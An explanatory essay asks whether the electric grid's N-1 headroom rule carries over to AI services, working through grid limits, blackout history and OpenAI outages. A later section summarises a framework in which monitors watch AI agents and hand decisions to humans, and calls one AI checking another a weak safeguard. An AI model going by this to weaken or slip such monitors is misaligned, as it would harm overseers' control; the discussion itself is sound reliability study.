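# Does the power grid's N-1 headroom rule transfer to AI reliability?

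## How transmission operators keep room for one failure

The N-1 rule requires an electric power grid with N components to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. The components are large generators, transformers, and the high-voltage lines that carry power between regions. The unplanned loss of one is called a contingency, and headroom is the capacity left unused to take over a failed component's load. To meet the rule, transmission operators (the companies that run the high-voltage network) normally load their lines well below capacity. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 North American blackout, lists the "N-1 criterion" among seven concepts behind the continent's reliability standards.

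An AI service can also lose a machine, a data center or a human reviewer without notice, so the rule seems worth applying there too. But it may not work without conditions that power engineers take for granted, such as a known limit for every component and a way to calculate where the load goes when one fails.

### What limits a line

Heat is the most familiar limit. Current warms a line's conductors, which expand and sag toward the trees and roads below. Enough heat also shortens the life of the metal. So the owner gives each line a rating, the most load it may carry. The component with the lowest limit sets the rating for the whole path, so a line with heavy conductors and a weak switch at one end has the rating of the switch. Some owners adjust the rating for air temperature, since a line sheds heat faster in the cold.

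Low voltage can limit how much power a line carries before overheating does. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields and delivers no net energy. Unless equipment near the customers supplies more reactive power, the voltage there drops. Many motors then draw more current to do the same work, which lowers the voltage further. Beyond some level of power transfer, this cycle continues until the voltage collapses.

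Stability is harder to picture. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and the power that flows between two ends of a line depends on how far one end runs ahead of the other. Ignoring losses, the relation is

P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin δ

where P is the power, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and δ is the angle between the two voltage waves. More power needs a wider angle, up to 90 degrees. Past that point extra push from the sending generators only makes them speed up, and they fall out of step with the rest. If one of several parallel lines fails, the reactance between the two ends goes up, so the ceiling on P comes down just when the surviving lines have more to carry. Operators stay well short of the ceiling because any sudden disturbance makes the angle swing.

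The North American term that covers all of these is the System Operating Limit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the binding reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, and NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* explains how the term has changed. The older definition described a single value, whichever one satisfied "the most limiting of the prescribed operating criteria." The current definition takes in "All Facility Ratings, System Voltage Limits, and stability limits" that apply to the grid in its present configuration and that operators use to judge its state before and after a contingency. ("Facility" here means a line, a transformer or a similar item.)

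The tightest limit still governs. Where voltage is strong and the generators are in no danger of falling out of step, the tightest limit will be a line's thermal rating. In an area prone to low voltage after a failure, operators may have to keep a line's load far below the level that would overheat it. The new wording corrects a habit of calculating one safe megawatt figure in advance and then trusting it. NERC's drafters wanted operators to know every limit and to check them all against both the current state of the grid and its expected state after the next failure.

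### Three lines that cannot carry the sum of their ratings

The second check usually gives the lower number. For example, three parallel lines, A, B and C, might carry power from a region of cheap generators to a city. Each is rated at 1,000 megawatts (MW), for a total of 3,000 MW. The power divides according to the lines' electrical properties, and in this case A takes 50% of the total, B 30% and C 20%. An operator cannot simply send more down C, because most lines lack devices, such as phase-shifting transformers, that can alter the split.

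With all three lines in service, A reaches its 1,000 MW limit when the total transfer is 2,000 MW. B then carries 600 MW and C carries 400 MW, so a third of the nominal capacity cannot be used even when no line has failed.

Now suppose B fails. Its flow moves to A and C in the proportion they already share, which is 5 to 2. Line A then carries 5/7 of the total, and it reaches its rating when the total is 1,000 ÷ (5/7) = 1,400 MW. The other two failures are milder:

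| Lines in service | Share on A | Share on B | Share on C | Largest transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2,000 MW |
| A has failed | – | 60% | 40% | 1,667 MW |
| B has failed | 71.4% | – | 28.6% | 1,400 MW |
| C has failed | 62.5% | 37.5% | – | 1,600 MW |

The operator does not know which line will fail, so the limit has to be the lowest figure in the last column, 1,400 MW. For any set of parallel lines the same calculation is

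N-1 limit = the smallest value of Rₗ (1 − sₖ) / sₗ

taken over every possible failed line k and every surviving line l, where R is a line's rating and s is its normal share of the flow. (The limit with nothing out of service also has to hold, but here it is higher.)

Losing A, the busiest line, does the least harm. A is the bottleneck, and without it the other two lines split the flow more evenly than before. Losing B does the most harm because it pushes the most power onto A, which was already closest to its rating. Adding the ratings of the two surviving lines gives 2,000 MW whichever line fails, which is 600 MW too high in the worst case.

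At a transfer of 1,400 MW, lines A, B and C carry 700, 420 and 280 MW. Together they have 1,600 MW of unused capacity, yet the operator cannot add a megawatt. If B failed, 5/7 of its 420 MW would shift to A, using all 300 MW of A's spare capacity. C has 720 MW spare but would receive only the other 120 MW, because the physics of the network determines how the load divides.

The 300 MW on A also differs from a safety margin, which engineers keep because they do not know the limit or the load exactly. The operator knows A's rating and can calculate how much load B's failure would add. If the rating were doubtful, the operator would need an allowance beyond the 300 MW.

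In NERC's terms, the operating limit in this example is A's rating. Holding the total transfer to 1,400 MW is an operating plan, one of several ways to keep A within its rating if B fails.

### Ratings that last for minutes

A line takes time to heat up, so it can carry more for a quarter of an hour than it can carry all day. Owners therefore publish a normal rating, which the equipment can bear through the daily cycle without losing life, and one or more emergency ratings that hold for a stated time and accept some wear. NERC illustrates their use with a line that has a normal rating of 800 MVA, a four-hour rating of 900 and a 15-minute rating of 950. (MVA, or megavolt-amperes, counts reactive power as well as useful power.)

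Suppose this line is carrying 500 MVA, well within all its ratings, but a computer simulation shows that the failure of another component would immediately raise the flow to 975 MVA. That exceeds the line's highest rating, 950 MVA, so any response after the failure would come too late. The operator has to act now, even though the line is only five-eighths full, by shifting output between generators or reconfiguring the network until the simulated flow after the failure is below 950 MVA.

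If the simulation instead shows the flow jumping to 925, the line could tolerate it for 15 minutes. An operator with a plan that could bring the flow down to an acceptable level in that time may leave things as they are and watch the line closely. Without such a plan, the operator must act in advance to bring the simulated flow below 900, where the four-hour rating applies.

The same reasoning loosens the limit in the three-line example. If each line has a 15-minute rating of 1,200 MW, A can carry that much for a short while after B fails, so the transfer can go up to 1,200 ÷ (5/7) = 1,680 MW. The operator must then be able to cut the transfer by 280 MW within 15 minutes of B's failure, because A can carry only 1,000 MW after that. Fast generators near the city could make up the difference. Operators could also cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding, but NERC's framework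 accepts planned manual load shedding only after operators have used every other adjustment. An operator who cannot rely on any of these measures must limit the transfer to 1,400 MW.

### Testing the next failure before it happens

The simulation behind these decisions is called contingency analysis. It starts from measurements of the grid's present state, removes one component, and calculates the resulting flows and voltages. It then restores that component and repeats the calculation for the next. The output is a list of warnings, each showing which component would be overloaded, by how much, and which loss would cause it.

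NERC requires each transmission operator to assess the grid in this way at least once every 30 minutes. Demand, generation and the list of working equipment all change through the day, and a real failure also changes the starting point for the next assessment. In one NERC example, the load on a line jumps to 925 MVA after a failure elsewhere, as the simulation predicted. The operator has 15 minutes to relieve it. In the meantime, a new assessment shows that another failure would raise the load on the same line to 975 MVA. The grid is no longer ready for another failure, and the operator has to fix that while still relieving the line.

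For parallel lines, the shares in the table above are enough for the calculation. On a real network, engineers often use line outage distribution factors, each of which gives the fraction of a failed line's flow that would move to a particular other line. The factor for line A when line B fails is 5/7. A large grid has thousands of components to test, and 5,000 components make about 12.5 million pairs. This is one practical reason why the rule covers only single failures, and why operators who do look at double failures choose a few by judgment.

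### Which failures count

The phrase "any one component" does not specify what counts as a component or which losses are worth preparing for. The standard TPL-001 specifies both in detail for planners, who decide years ahead what to build. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020) sets out the standard's current text, which took effect in the United States in July 2023.

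The core requirement is that the grid stay stable after losing any one generator, transmission circuit, transformer, shunt device (equipment that supports voltage) or pole of a direct-current line. Every facility must also stay within its ratings, voltages must stay within bounds, and the failure must not set off a chain of others. Customers may lose power if the failed equipment was their connection to the grid, but planners may not rely on disconnecting anyone else. A narrow exception lets planners include cuts to a limited amount of load, never more than 75 MW in the United States, after a public process.

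Other failures get gentler treatment as they become rarer:

| Event | May planners rely on cutting off other customers? |
|---|---|
| Loss of one generator, circuit, transformer or shunt device | No, apart from the narrow exception |
| Loss of a generator, then readjustment, then loss of another component | No, with the same exception |
| Short circuit plus a circuit breaker that sticks | Usually not above 300 kilovolts; yes at lower voltages |
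| Loss of a line or transformer, then readjustment, then loss of another | Yes |
| Loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers | Yes |
| Extreme events, such as loss of a whole substation | Planners must study them, with no duty to build for them |

Engineers call the failures that a grid has to withstand credible contingencies. Which failures qualify is partly a matter of judgment. For example, losing two circuits that share towers counts as a single event only if they share them for more than a mile. Continental Europe sets the boundary slightly differently, treating the loss of a double-circuit line as an "exceptional" contingency and leaving the loss of an entire substation out of planning altogether.

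The extreme events in NERC's standard include losing every line in one corridor, every unit at one power station, or two power stations together. The standard's examples of what could cause the loss of two stations include a failed gas pipeline, a wildfire, a successful cyberattack, and a shared design problem that shuts down several nuclear plants. If a simulation shows that an extreme event would black out a wide area through cascading failures, planners must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less damaging, but they need not carry them out. The N-1 rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the grid can withstand a single cause that disables many components. NERC has since addressed one such cause, extreme temperatures, in a separate planning standard, TPL-008-1. Its effective date is April 1, 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP March 2026 Update Letter* (2026).

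Several rows of the table cover two failures with time for operators to readjust the grid between them, a sequence engineers write as N-1-1. TPL-001 classes the same two losses as an extreme event if there is no time to readjust. In the three-line example, suppose B fails while the transfer is 1,400 MW. A then carries 1,000 MW and C carries 400 MW, both within their ratings. If A or C failed next, the last line would have to carry all 1,400 MW. The operator therefore uses the time between failures to reduce the transfer to 1,000 MW, or to 1,200 MW with the 15-minute rating and a plan for using it, so that either line could carry it alone.

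Planned maintenance uses up the same room as a contingency, although it does not count as one. With B out for repairs, the limit is 1,000 MW from the start. TPL-001 therefore requires planners to test single failures on top of important scheduled outages. They must also consider the effects of losing major equipment, such as a large transformer, when a replacement could take a year or more to arrive.

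### Building the rule into the dispatch

Dispatch is the decision about how much each generator should produce. Left to cost alone, it would run the cheapest generators first and work upward until supply met demand. Security-constrained dispatch looks for the cheapest arrangement that also passes the contingency tests. In a common simplified form, which leaves out losses and covers only line failures, the problem is to

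minimize Σ cᵢ(Pᵢ)

subject to

Σ Pᵢ = D

Pᵢ(min) ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ(max), for every generator i

|fₗ| ≤ Rₗ, for every line l

|fₗ + dₗₖ fₖ| ≤ Eₗ, for every credible failure of a line k and every other line l

Here Pᵢ is the output of generator i, cᵢ is its cost and D is total demand. The flow on line l is fₗ, which depends on all the generators' outputs. Rₗ is the line's normal rating and Eₗ is the emergency rating that applies after a failure. The distribution factor dₗₖ is the share of line k's flow that would move to line l if line k failed. The last condition adds the N-1 rule to an ordinary dispatch problem.

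In an example with invented prices, the city needs 1,800 MW, distant generators charge $20 per megawatt-hour, and local ones charge $50. Without the last condition, the city would import all its power for $36,000 an hour, since the three lines can carry 2,000 MW when intact. With the condition, and without emergency ratings, imports stop at 1,400 MW and local generators supply the remaining 400 MW, for a total of $48,000 an hour. The city therefore pays an extra $12,000 for every hour in which no line fails.

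The formula weights every contingency on the list equally, regardless of how likely it is. A line that has never failed imposes a full constraint, just as one that fails every summer does. This equal weighting is the main complaint of engineers who prefer probabilistic methods.

### Where the rule came from

The practice behind the N-1 rule is older than the Northeast blackout of November 9, 1965, which cut off power to about 30 million people in the United States and Canada. The Federal Power Commission (1965), reporting to President Johnson four weeks after the blackout, described how planners already simulated the grid with equipment out of service and then added more severe "but credible" incidents. In one of the report's examples of the practice working, high winds in January 1964 blew sheet metal into a Kentucky substation and cut off a power station that was producing 1,250 MW. Neighboring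 systems covered nearly all of the loss at once, the local utility's generators took over within about four and a half minutes, and only a small amount of industrial load lost power.

The 1965 blackout began with a limit the operators did not know about. Five parallel lines carried power north from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric station, at Niagara, toward Toronto. Each had a backup relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when it detects trouble. In 1963, when the lines carried much less power, engineers had set these relays to act at about 375 MW, well below the lines' capacity. By November 1965 the flow on one line averaged 356 MW. An ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the relay's setting, and the relay disconnected the line, which was healthy. The other four lines took on its load, exceeded their own relay settings, and disconnected in turn, all within about two and a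 half seconds.

After one of the five lines was lost, the other four should have been able to carry its power without overheating, but their relays were set to disconnect them at about 375 MW each. Roughly 1,500 MW had been flowing toward Toronto, so even an equal split would have put each remaining line at that limit. Once those lines tripped too, the 1,500 MW reversed direction and surged into New York State. The Federal Power Commission noted that planners had provided for the loss of the lines to Canada at another large station, on the St. Lawrence River, but nobody had anticipated losing all five lines together at Niagara.

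The utilities farther south had a different kind of headroom, spare generating capacity, but could not use it in time. Generators already running in New England and around New York City together had about 1,650 MW to spare, against a shortfall of around 1,100 MW. Most of that capacity was in steam plants, which take minutes to raise their output. One unit in New York City had about 350 MW of it but had added only 110 MW by the time the city's system failed.

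The blackout changed the institutions around the rule more than the rule itself. Utilities voluntarily formed regional reliability organizations, as the National Academies recount. In 1967 the Federal Power Commission followed its first report with a three-volume one, whose 34 recommendations centered on coordinated planning and operation, according to *Prevention of power failures* (Friedlander, 1968). Federal regulators certified NERC as the country's electric reliability organization in 2006. NERC's planning standard now covers both weaknesses that the 1965 blackout exposed. Planners may count on a readjustment only if operators can complete it within the time the ratings allow. When they simulate a failure, they must also disconnect any line whose new flow exceeds its relay limit. A simulation like this at Niagara, with the real relay settings, would have shown the other four lines disconnecting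 after the first.

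## The argument for applying the rule to AI, and what it assumes

The five lines at Niagara disconnected within about two and a half seconds, so nobody could have stepped in after the first one disconnected. Only measures already in place could have saved the other four. The argument for applying the N-1 rule to AI starts from this problem, because AI services also spread their load over many components and can lose them faster than people can react.

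A large AI service runs many replicas, which are copies of the same model on different machines. Software called a load balancer sends each request to one of them. When a replica fails, the load balancer sends its requests to the others. If the others were already close to their limit, they slow down and requests time out. The load balancer may then take the slow replicas out of service, leaving fewer machines for the same work. In August 2003, a similar cascade on the power grid spread from Ohio across much of the northeastern United States and into Canada in about seven minutes.

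Computers also work too fast for people to catch a failure as it spreads. A program can send a model thousands of requests while an engineer is reading the first alert. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security risks advanced AI brings to critical infrastructure, warns that trouble there can spread "at machine speed" and that an organization's slow response makes it worse.

AI customers have also come to expect something like a utility. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared training a large language model to building a grid. The company that trains the model then sells metered access to it, and customers expect low delay, high uptime and consistent quality. Karpathy likened an outage at a leading provider to an "intelligence brownout." He added that customers can switch to another company's model, much as a building with a transfer switch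 can change from the grid to a generator.

Computer engineers learned to use redundancy independently of the grid. In *Mission-Critical AI*, Sardana (2026) describes how distributed systems (groups of computers that work as one) came to rely on redundancy, fault isolation and graceful degradation, and argues that AI systems should inherit all three. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which compares data centers with the grid, likens data-center reliability to RAID, a way of storing data across several disks so that it survives the loss of one. The N-1 rule would make this practice more disciplined, because it requires operators to size the reserve for the worst single failure, check it again every half hour, and pay for it even when nothing fails.

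So AI services need protection that is in place before a failure. It is harder to say whether spare capacity can provide that protection, and the answer may depend on what kind of capacity an AI system is short of.

### Three meanings of capacity

| Kind of capacity | Limit | Component | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving capacity | Work completed per second at acceptable speed | A server, a replica or a data center | A server crashes or a data center goes offline |
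| Competence | The hardest task done at an acceptable success rate | A model or agent responsible for part of a job | The model fails at a task that others relied on it to do |
| Oversight capacity | Decisions checked properly in a given time | A human reviewer or an automated monitor | A reviewer is absent or a monitor stops working |

Serving capacity is the closest AI equivalent to a power line's capacity. Because requests vary in length, engineers often count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, instead of requests. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of real incidents, makes recommendations that mostly resemble grid practice. It advises companies to treat capacity as a formal service target, forecast the growth in tokens, and automatically move traffic away from failing equipment, taking into account how much capacity remains elsewhere.

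One way to express the limit of an AI system's competence is the task horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Competence is an unusual kind of capacity because difficulty does not divide the way electric power does when two lines share a flow that neither could carry alone. A diagnosis that is too hard for one model will usually be too hard for two copies of it. If the model fails, the backup has to be able to do the whole task.

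The limit may also lack a clear edge. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as separate from capability, so that a less capable system can still be reliable "within its envelope." Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One always fails at the same fifth of the tasks, and the other has an 80% chance on every task. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues compute a consistency score of

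(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and then average the scores over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent. With the second, they have no safe region to stay inside, although the two agents have the same accuracy.

Oversight capacity is easier to count. If five reviewers can each check 40 decisions an hour and the AI produces 200, all five are fully occupied. When one goes home sick, 40 decisions an hour either wait, go through unchecked, or get a hurried look from the remaining four. Hurried checks may be hard to spot, because the number completed each hour stays at 200.

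### Headroom is different from a safety margin

Suppose a company tests a server and finds that it can handle 100 requests per second. The engineers suspect that real requests will be longer than the test ones, so they send it only 50 per second. The unused half is a safety margin, with a safety factor of 2. But the company has no headroom, because no other server can take over if this one fails.

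A second company has two of these servers and trusts the test result. It sends 50 requests per second to each, so that either server could carry all 100 if the other failed. The unused half of each server's capacity is headroom, and there is no safety margin. If the true limit is 90 and one server fails, the other will be overloaded.

Every server in this example runs at 50% of its tested limit, so utilization alone does not show what the unused half is for. That half cannot fully serve both purposes at once. If the second company thinks the true limit could be as low as 80 requests per second, it should accept no more than that in total, or 40 per server.

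A safety margin is easy to confuse with headroom when the capacity in question is competence. If a hospital gives a model only cases much easier than the hardest ones it can handle, that is a safety margin, even though it resembles loading a line below its rating. It may well prevent errors, but the N-1 rule is about headroom, which here would be a doctor or a different model with the skill and free time to take over a case when the first model fails. A finding that AI systems make fewer mistakes on easy work would therefore be a good reason to give them easy work, but it would not show that the rule transfers.

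### Seven premises

Seven conditions make the N-1 rule work on the grid, though most have exceptions even there.

1. **The remaining components can be sized to carry a lost one's load.** Power is interchangeable, so a larger line can do a smaller one's work. In the three-line example, a stronger line A would raise the 1,400 MW limit. Without a substitute, headroom elsewhere is useless, as it is to customers whose only connection to the grid has failed.

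2. **Load moves predictably after a failure.** The 1,400 MW limit depends on knowing how much of line B's flow would move to line A. Physics determines the split on the grid, while software determines it in a data center, as *From Barrier to Bridge* points out. Engineers can therefore choose where an AI service's load goes, but a faulty update can change it too.

3. **The survivors do not share the cause.** The 300 MW of headroom on line A does nothing if the storm that brings down B also brings down A. NERC's planning standard requires protection against only some shared causes, such as the failure of a tower that carries two circuits.

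4. **A failed component is seen to have failed.** When a line short-circuits, relays can detect it and disconnect the line in less than a tenth of a second. Only then does its load move to the lines with room for it. Operators also need to know about the loss so that they can prepare for the next one. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble started, was not working. An AI model may give no alarm at all, since it can keep running while its answers get steadily worse, as Sardana observes.

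5. **The limit can be measured.** Contingency analysis compares a simulated flow with a rating, so a wrong rating makes the comparison worthless. In 2003 FirstEnergy was using an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA for its Sammis-Star line, while a neighboring utility and two regional coordinators were using 1,076. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have looked safe to FirstEnergy and dangerous to the others. The loss of this line set off the wider cascade.

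6. **Demand does not jump as capacity falls.** The calculation for the three lines holds the total transfer at 1,400 MW while B fails. If demand rose by 10% at that moment, A would have to carry 1,100 MW, which is 100 MW over its rating. Household customers rarely know that a distant line has failed, so they have no reason to use more power. Motors that draw extra current at low voltage are a known exception. Large AI data centers can also upset the calculation: Power Magazine's *AI Workloads Compressing Data Center Failure Timelines* describes a NERC alert about sudden swings of more than 1,000 MW in their demand. Users of an AI service, by contrast, often do respond to a failure by asking again, and so do their programs.

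7. **The reserve is worth its cost.** The city in the earlier dispatch example pays an extra $12,000 an hour to be ready for a failure. It makes sense to pay this when a blackout would do far more damage, much of it to people who had no say in how heavily the lines were loaded. Utilities also have a duty to serve and regulated profits. *From Barrier to Bridge* contrasts this with data-center companies, whose main incentive is to reach the market quickly and whose profits have no cap. An AI company can decide that an occasional outage is cheaper than idle machines, and for some services it may be right.

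The first six premises determine whether a reserve would work when a component fails, and the last determines whether it is worth buying. One false premise does not necessarily rule out a reserve. If the limit is uncertain, for example, engineers can add a safety margin to the headroom. If the surviving components share the cause of the failure, adding more identical ones will not help, and the reserve has to be of a different kind.

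### Grid practice as a model for AI agents

In *Assured Autonomy*, operations researchers Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) apply the power grid's approach to AI agents, systems that take actions such as placing orders or routing vehicles. Their central claim is that an agent with more freedom needs more explicit constraints, and they argue that the grid already operates on this principle. Grid operators prepare for a defined set of failures, including N-1-1 sequences, rather than aiming for good results on average.

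Dai and colleagues call this "minimax reasoning embedded in institutions." Minimax means choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. An ordinary planner would choose a decision rule θ to minimize the expected loss, given a best guess P₀ about how likely various circumstances are. The robust version is

min over θ of [ max over P in 𝒫(P₀) of E_P[C(θ, x)] ]

where x is what actually happens, C is the resulting loss, and 𝒫(P₀) is a set of plausible alternatives to the best guess. An imagined adversary picks the worst alternative in the set, and the planner picks the rule that does best against it. In the three-line example the adversary would remove line B.

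One of the paper's examples is an agent that manages stock for a factory and a distribution center. The adversary controls customer demand, shipping delays and the factory's capacity. Monitors track signs of trouble as the agent runs, such as late deliveries or orders that swing more widely than demand. If a measure crosses its threshold, the system falls back to a simple, cautious reordering rule. If the trouble persists, a person has to authorize further decisions. These steps correspond fairly closely to a grid control room's alarms, operating plans and emergency measures, the last of which is controlled load shedding.

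The adversary in this scheme is less well defined than the one on the grid. N-1 planners work from a list of components, and anyone can check whether a given transformer is on it. Dai and colleagues prefer a computer search over a continuous range of bad circumstances, because a list made by hand will miss some. Someone still has to set the width of that range. Dai and colleagues suggest calibrating it on past periods of stress, but a newly deployed agent may not have any.

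The paper is a conceptual framework and does not test whether agents governed this way fail less often. It borrows more of the grid's planning discipline than of its headroom. Where it discusses the N-1 rule directly, the rule constrains AI software that helps run a power grid, and the components that may fail are still lines and generators. Its discussion of hospitals comes closer to the question of reserves. There it calls having one AI check another "a weak safeguard" because the two often share data and blind spots. It also advises designers to consider human reviewers' workload when they set alarm thresholds.

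That advice doesn't specify how large the reserve should be. Suppose a company runs 50 stock-keeping agents on the same model and has enough staff to take over from one of them. This staffing satisfies the N-1 rule. If an update to the model pushes all 50 past their thresholds on the same afternoon, the staff will have 50 times the work they planned for.

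## Spare serving capacity when one replica or region is lost

The N-1 rule seems to suit machines that answer requests better than staff who stand in for AI agents, because any replica of a model can do the work of any other. Serving capacity should therefore easily meet the rule's first premise, that the remaining components can be sized to carry a lost one's load. Yet OpenAI had two outages in 2026 that began when maintenance removed a single copy of a database and the remaining copies could not keep up.

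### From a request to a machine

When a large model receives a request, software first picks a region to handle it, meaning a geographic area where the provider has data centers. Cloud companies divide each region into zones. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the zones have separate power supplies and are far enough apart to protect them from the same tornado or earthquake, according to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Static stability using Availability Zones*. A load balancer then picks a replica in one of the zones. It regularly checks that each replica responds and stops using any that don't.

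A large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may not fit in the memory of one accelerator (a specialized chip such as a GPU), so engineers often spread each replica over a group of accelerators. If one fails, the whole replica usually stops because the others hold only part of the model. An N-1 rule would therefore need to count the whole group as the single component that can be lost.

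Other services have to confirm who the user is and fetch the conversation before the model can begin. These services rely on databases, which have replicas of their own. Often, one primary database accepts all changes, while read replicas hold copies of the data and answer queries. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes such a system at OpenAI, with a single primary and nearly 50 read replicas in several regions.

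The service with the least spare capacity limits how much a chain of services can handle, just as an undersized switch limits a power line with heavy conductors. Idle accelerators don't help customers who can't log in because the login service is overloaded.

### A limit that moves with the requests

A transmission line rated at 1,000 MW can carry that much power whoever is using it. A replica has no fixed rating in requests per second, because one user may want a one-word answer and the next a summary of a book.

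Processing an input and generating an answer also load a replica differently. The replica can process many input tokens together, so a long input mostly uses arithmetic capacity. It usually generates the answer one token at a time, reading the weights from memory at each step. Replicas therefore generate answers for many users at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them.

Memory limits how many users can share a replica at once. For each conversation in progress, the replica stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a replica's accelerators have 640 gigabytes (GB) of memory in total, the model's weights take up 400 GB, and the stored results take up 100 kilobytes per token. The remaining 240 GB can hold 240 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, or 24 of 100,000 tokens. If users start pasting in long documents, the replica may have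 room for 90% fewer conversations even though nothing has broken.

OpenAI may have run into something like this on July 30, 2026, when some ChatGPT conversations failed. OpenAI (2026) wrote that capacity was "insufficient for the amount of processing required by some conversations" but did not say whether those conversations were unusually long. Engineers began adding capacity about 66 minutes after the errors started, and service returned to normal 21 minutes later.

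A provider can still measure a limit for a given mix of requests. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends load testing, which means sending a system heavy traffic to find out how much it can handle. It warns against relying on old results, because a cluster may no longer handle the rate it could three months ago. The measured limit is somewhat like a power line rating that changes with the weather, but users' habits are harder to forecast than the temperature.

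### How much of the capacity may be in use

Suppose n equal units, each with capacity R, share a load L evenly. If one fails, each of the others has to carry L/(n − 1), which must be no more than R. The load therefore has to satisfy

L ≤ (n − 1)R

The total capacity is nR, so the largest share of it that can safely be in use is

(n − 1) / n

To survive two losses at once, the share falls to (n − 2)/n.

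| Equal units | Largest share in use, one loss covered | Extra capacity needed for one loss | Largest share in use, two losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | – |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 80% |

If the units differ in size, the worst single loss is that of the largest unit, and the remaining units must be able to carry the load.

The three power lines could not reach the two-thirds limit that the formula allows because their flow divided unevenly. A load balancer can send requests wherever there is room, so three equal replicas can come close to that limit. In this respect, an AI service can use its spare capacity better than the grid can.

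The formula works only if n counts the units whose loss the service must survive. In an example from AWS's *Availability with redundancy*, an older guide, a service needs ten servers at its busiest. If all ten are in one zone, an eleventh server there covers the loss of a server but not the loss of the zone. Covering the loss of a zone takes 20 servers if they are split evenly across two zones, but only 15 if they are split across three, since any two of the three zones still have ten servers. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's own services use the three-zone pattern, with each zone running at about 66% of its load-tested level.

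Dividing a service into many small units looks even cheaper, but more units means more failures. AWS gives an approximate formula for the fraction of time that a service with s spare units will be short of capacity:

f × (1 − α)^(s + 1)

Here α is each unit's availability, the fraction of time it works, and f is the number of ways to choose s + 1 units out of n. With two units that each work 99% of the time, one of them a spare, the service is short of capacity 0.01% of the time, or a little under an hour a year. With ten units and one spare, 45 different pairs can fail together, and the shortage rises to 0.45% of the time, about 39 hours a year. Most of the service would keep running during those hours, since eight units would usually still be working. With two spares among the ten, the shortage falls to about an hour a year. These figures assume that the units fail independently.

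Google recommends a second spare because engineers regularly take machines out of service on purpose, and another may fail during that time. Under its N + 2 rule, N machines must be able to handle peak traffic while the two largest are unavailable. Grid planners do something similar when they test single failures on top of scheduled outages.

Google allows the remaining machines to run in a "degraded mode" during such an event. When Google Search is overloaded, for example, it searches a smaller part of its index. Doing less work per request gives a server something like a power line's emergency rating, but users get slightly worse results.

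### Capacity that is already running

For critical services, AWS favors static stability, which means a system can keep working through a failure without acquiring anything new. It advises against the cheaper plan of running only the ten servers the service needs and starting more elsewhere if a zone fails.

The Amazon Builders' Library explains the principle by distinguishing the control plane, which makes changes to a system, from the data plane, which does the everyday work. Launching a server depends on the control plane, which has to find a physical machine, connect it to the network, set its security rules and record the results in several other systems. The control plane has more components than a running server, and the original failure may have affected it too. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* adds that launching replacements works only if the surviving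 zones have enough free machines. Many customers may want those machines at once.

AWS applies the N-1 rule to databases, though not under that name. It tells customers to set up read replicas so that the service can survive the loss of any one of them.

OpenAI had already found that replacing lost replicas can be slow. On the night of February 20, 2023, OpenAI's cloud provider carried out routine maintenance on the company's databases. The primary had a hot standby, a continuously updated copy ready to take over, and the switch went as planned. The read replicas had no such backup and failed to come back, some of them stuck in a recovery loop. It was a holiday weekend, and creating new replicas required help from staff who were not on call. Restoring the main text-completion service took two hours and 50 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Outage on all models* (2023). ChatGPT and the image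 generator DALL·E did not fully recover until 1:30 the next afternoon, more than 14 hours after the outage began.

Nine months later, on November 21, 2023, maintenance made both read replicas of another critical database fail at once. OpenAI later reported that 75% of requests to ChatGPT failed at the worst point. Engineers could not revive the replicas or start substitutes in other regions, so they eventually had the provider bring two new ones into service. Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) reported that the outage lasted over three hours.

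Headroom for one lost replica would not have been enough that day, because both replicas had failed. Extra replicas already running in another region might have been enough. Afterward, OpenAI promised to review all upcoming maintenance and keep enough "hot" standby capacity during that work.

### One replica lost, twice in six months

By January 2026 OpenAI had a policy much like the N-1 rule. Zhang, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the company kept several read replicas in each region with enough headroom, "ensuring that a single replica failure doesn't lead to a regional outage."

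Thirteen days later, on February 4, the company's cloud provider took one read replica offline for scheduled maintenance. ChatGPT used several such replicas to check who its users were and whether they had logged in. Traffic moved to the remaining replicas, which slowed down and faced heavy demand for connections, the limited number of links a database can keep open to other programs. The services that check users' identities began to fail, and in some cases their retries added to the load.

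The outage lasted 53 minutes, from 9:06 to 9:59 a.m. Pacific time, with a peak global error rate of about 18%. It affected the website most, while the API, through which other companies' programs use OpenAI's models, kept working. Engineers restored service by adding database connections and moving traffic away from the worst-affected clusters.

OpenAI (2026) blamed the sudden extra load and the retries, and did not state outright that the remaining replicas were too small for normal traffic. They might have coped if other services had resent fewer requests. But the first item on OpenAI's list of remedies was more replica capacity in critical regions, which suggests that headroom was at least part of the problem. OpenAI also promised to

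- spread the load among replicas more evenly
- make logins less dependent on this database
- improve automatic routing of traffic between regions
- detect a shortage of connections sooner
- make services wait longer before retrying.

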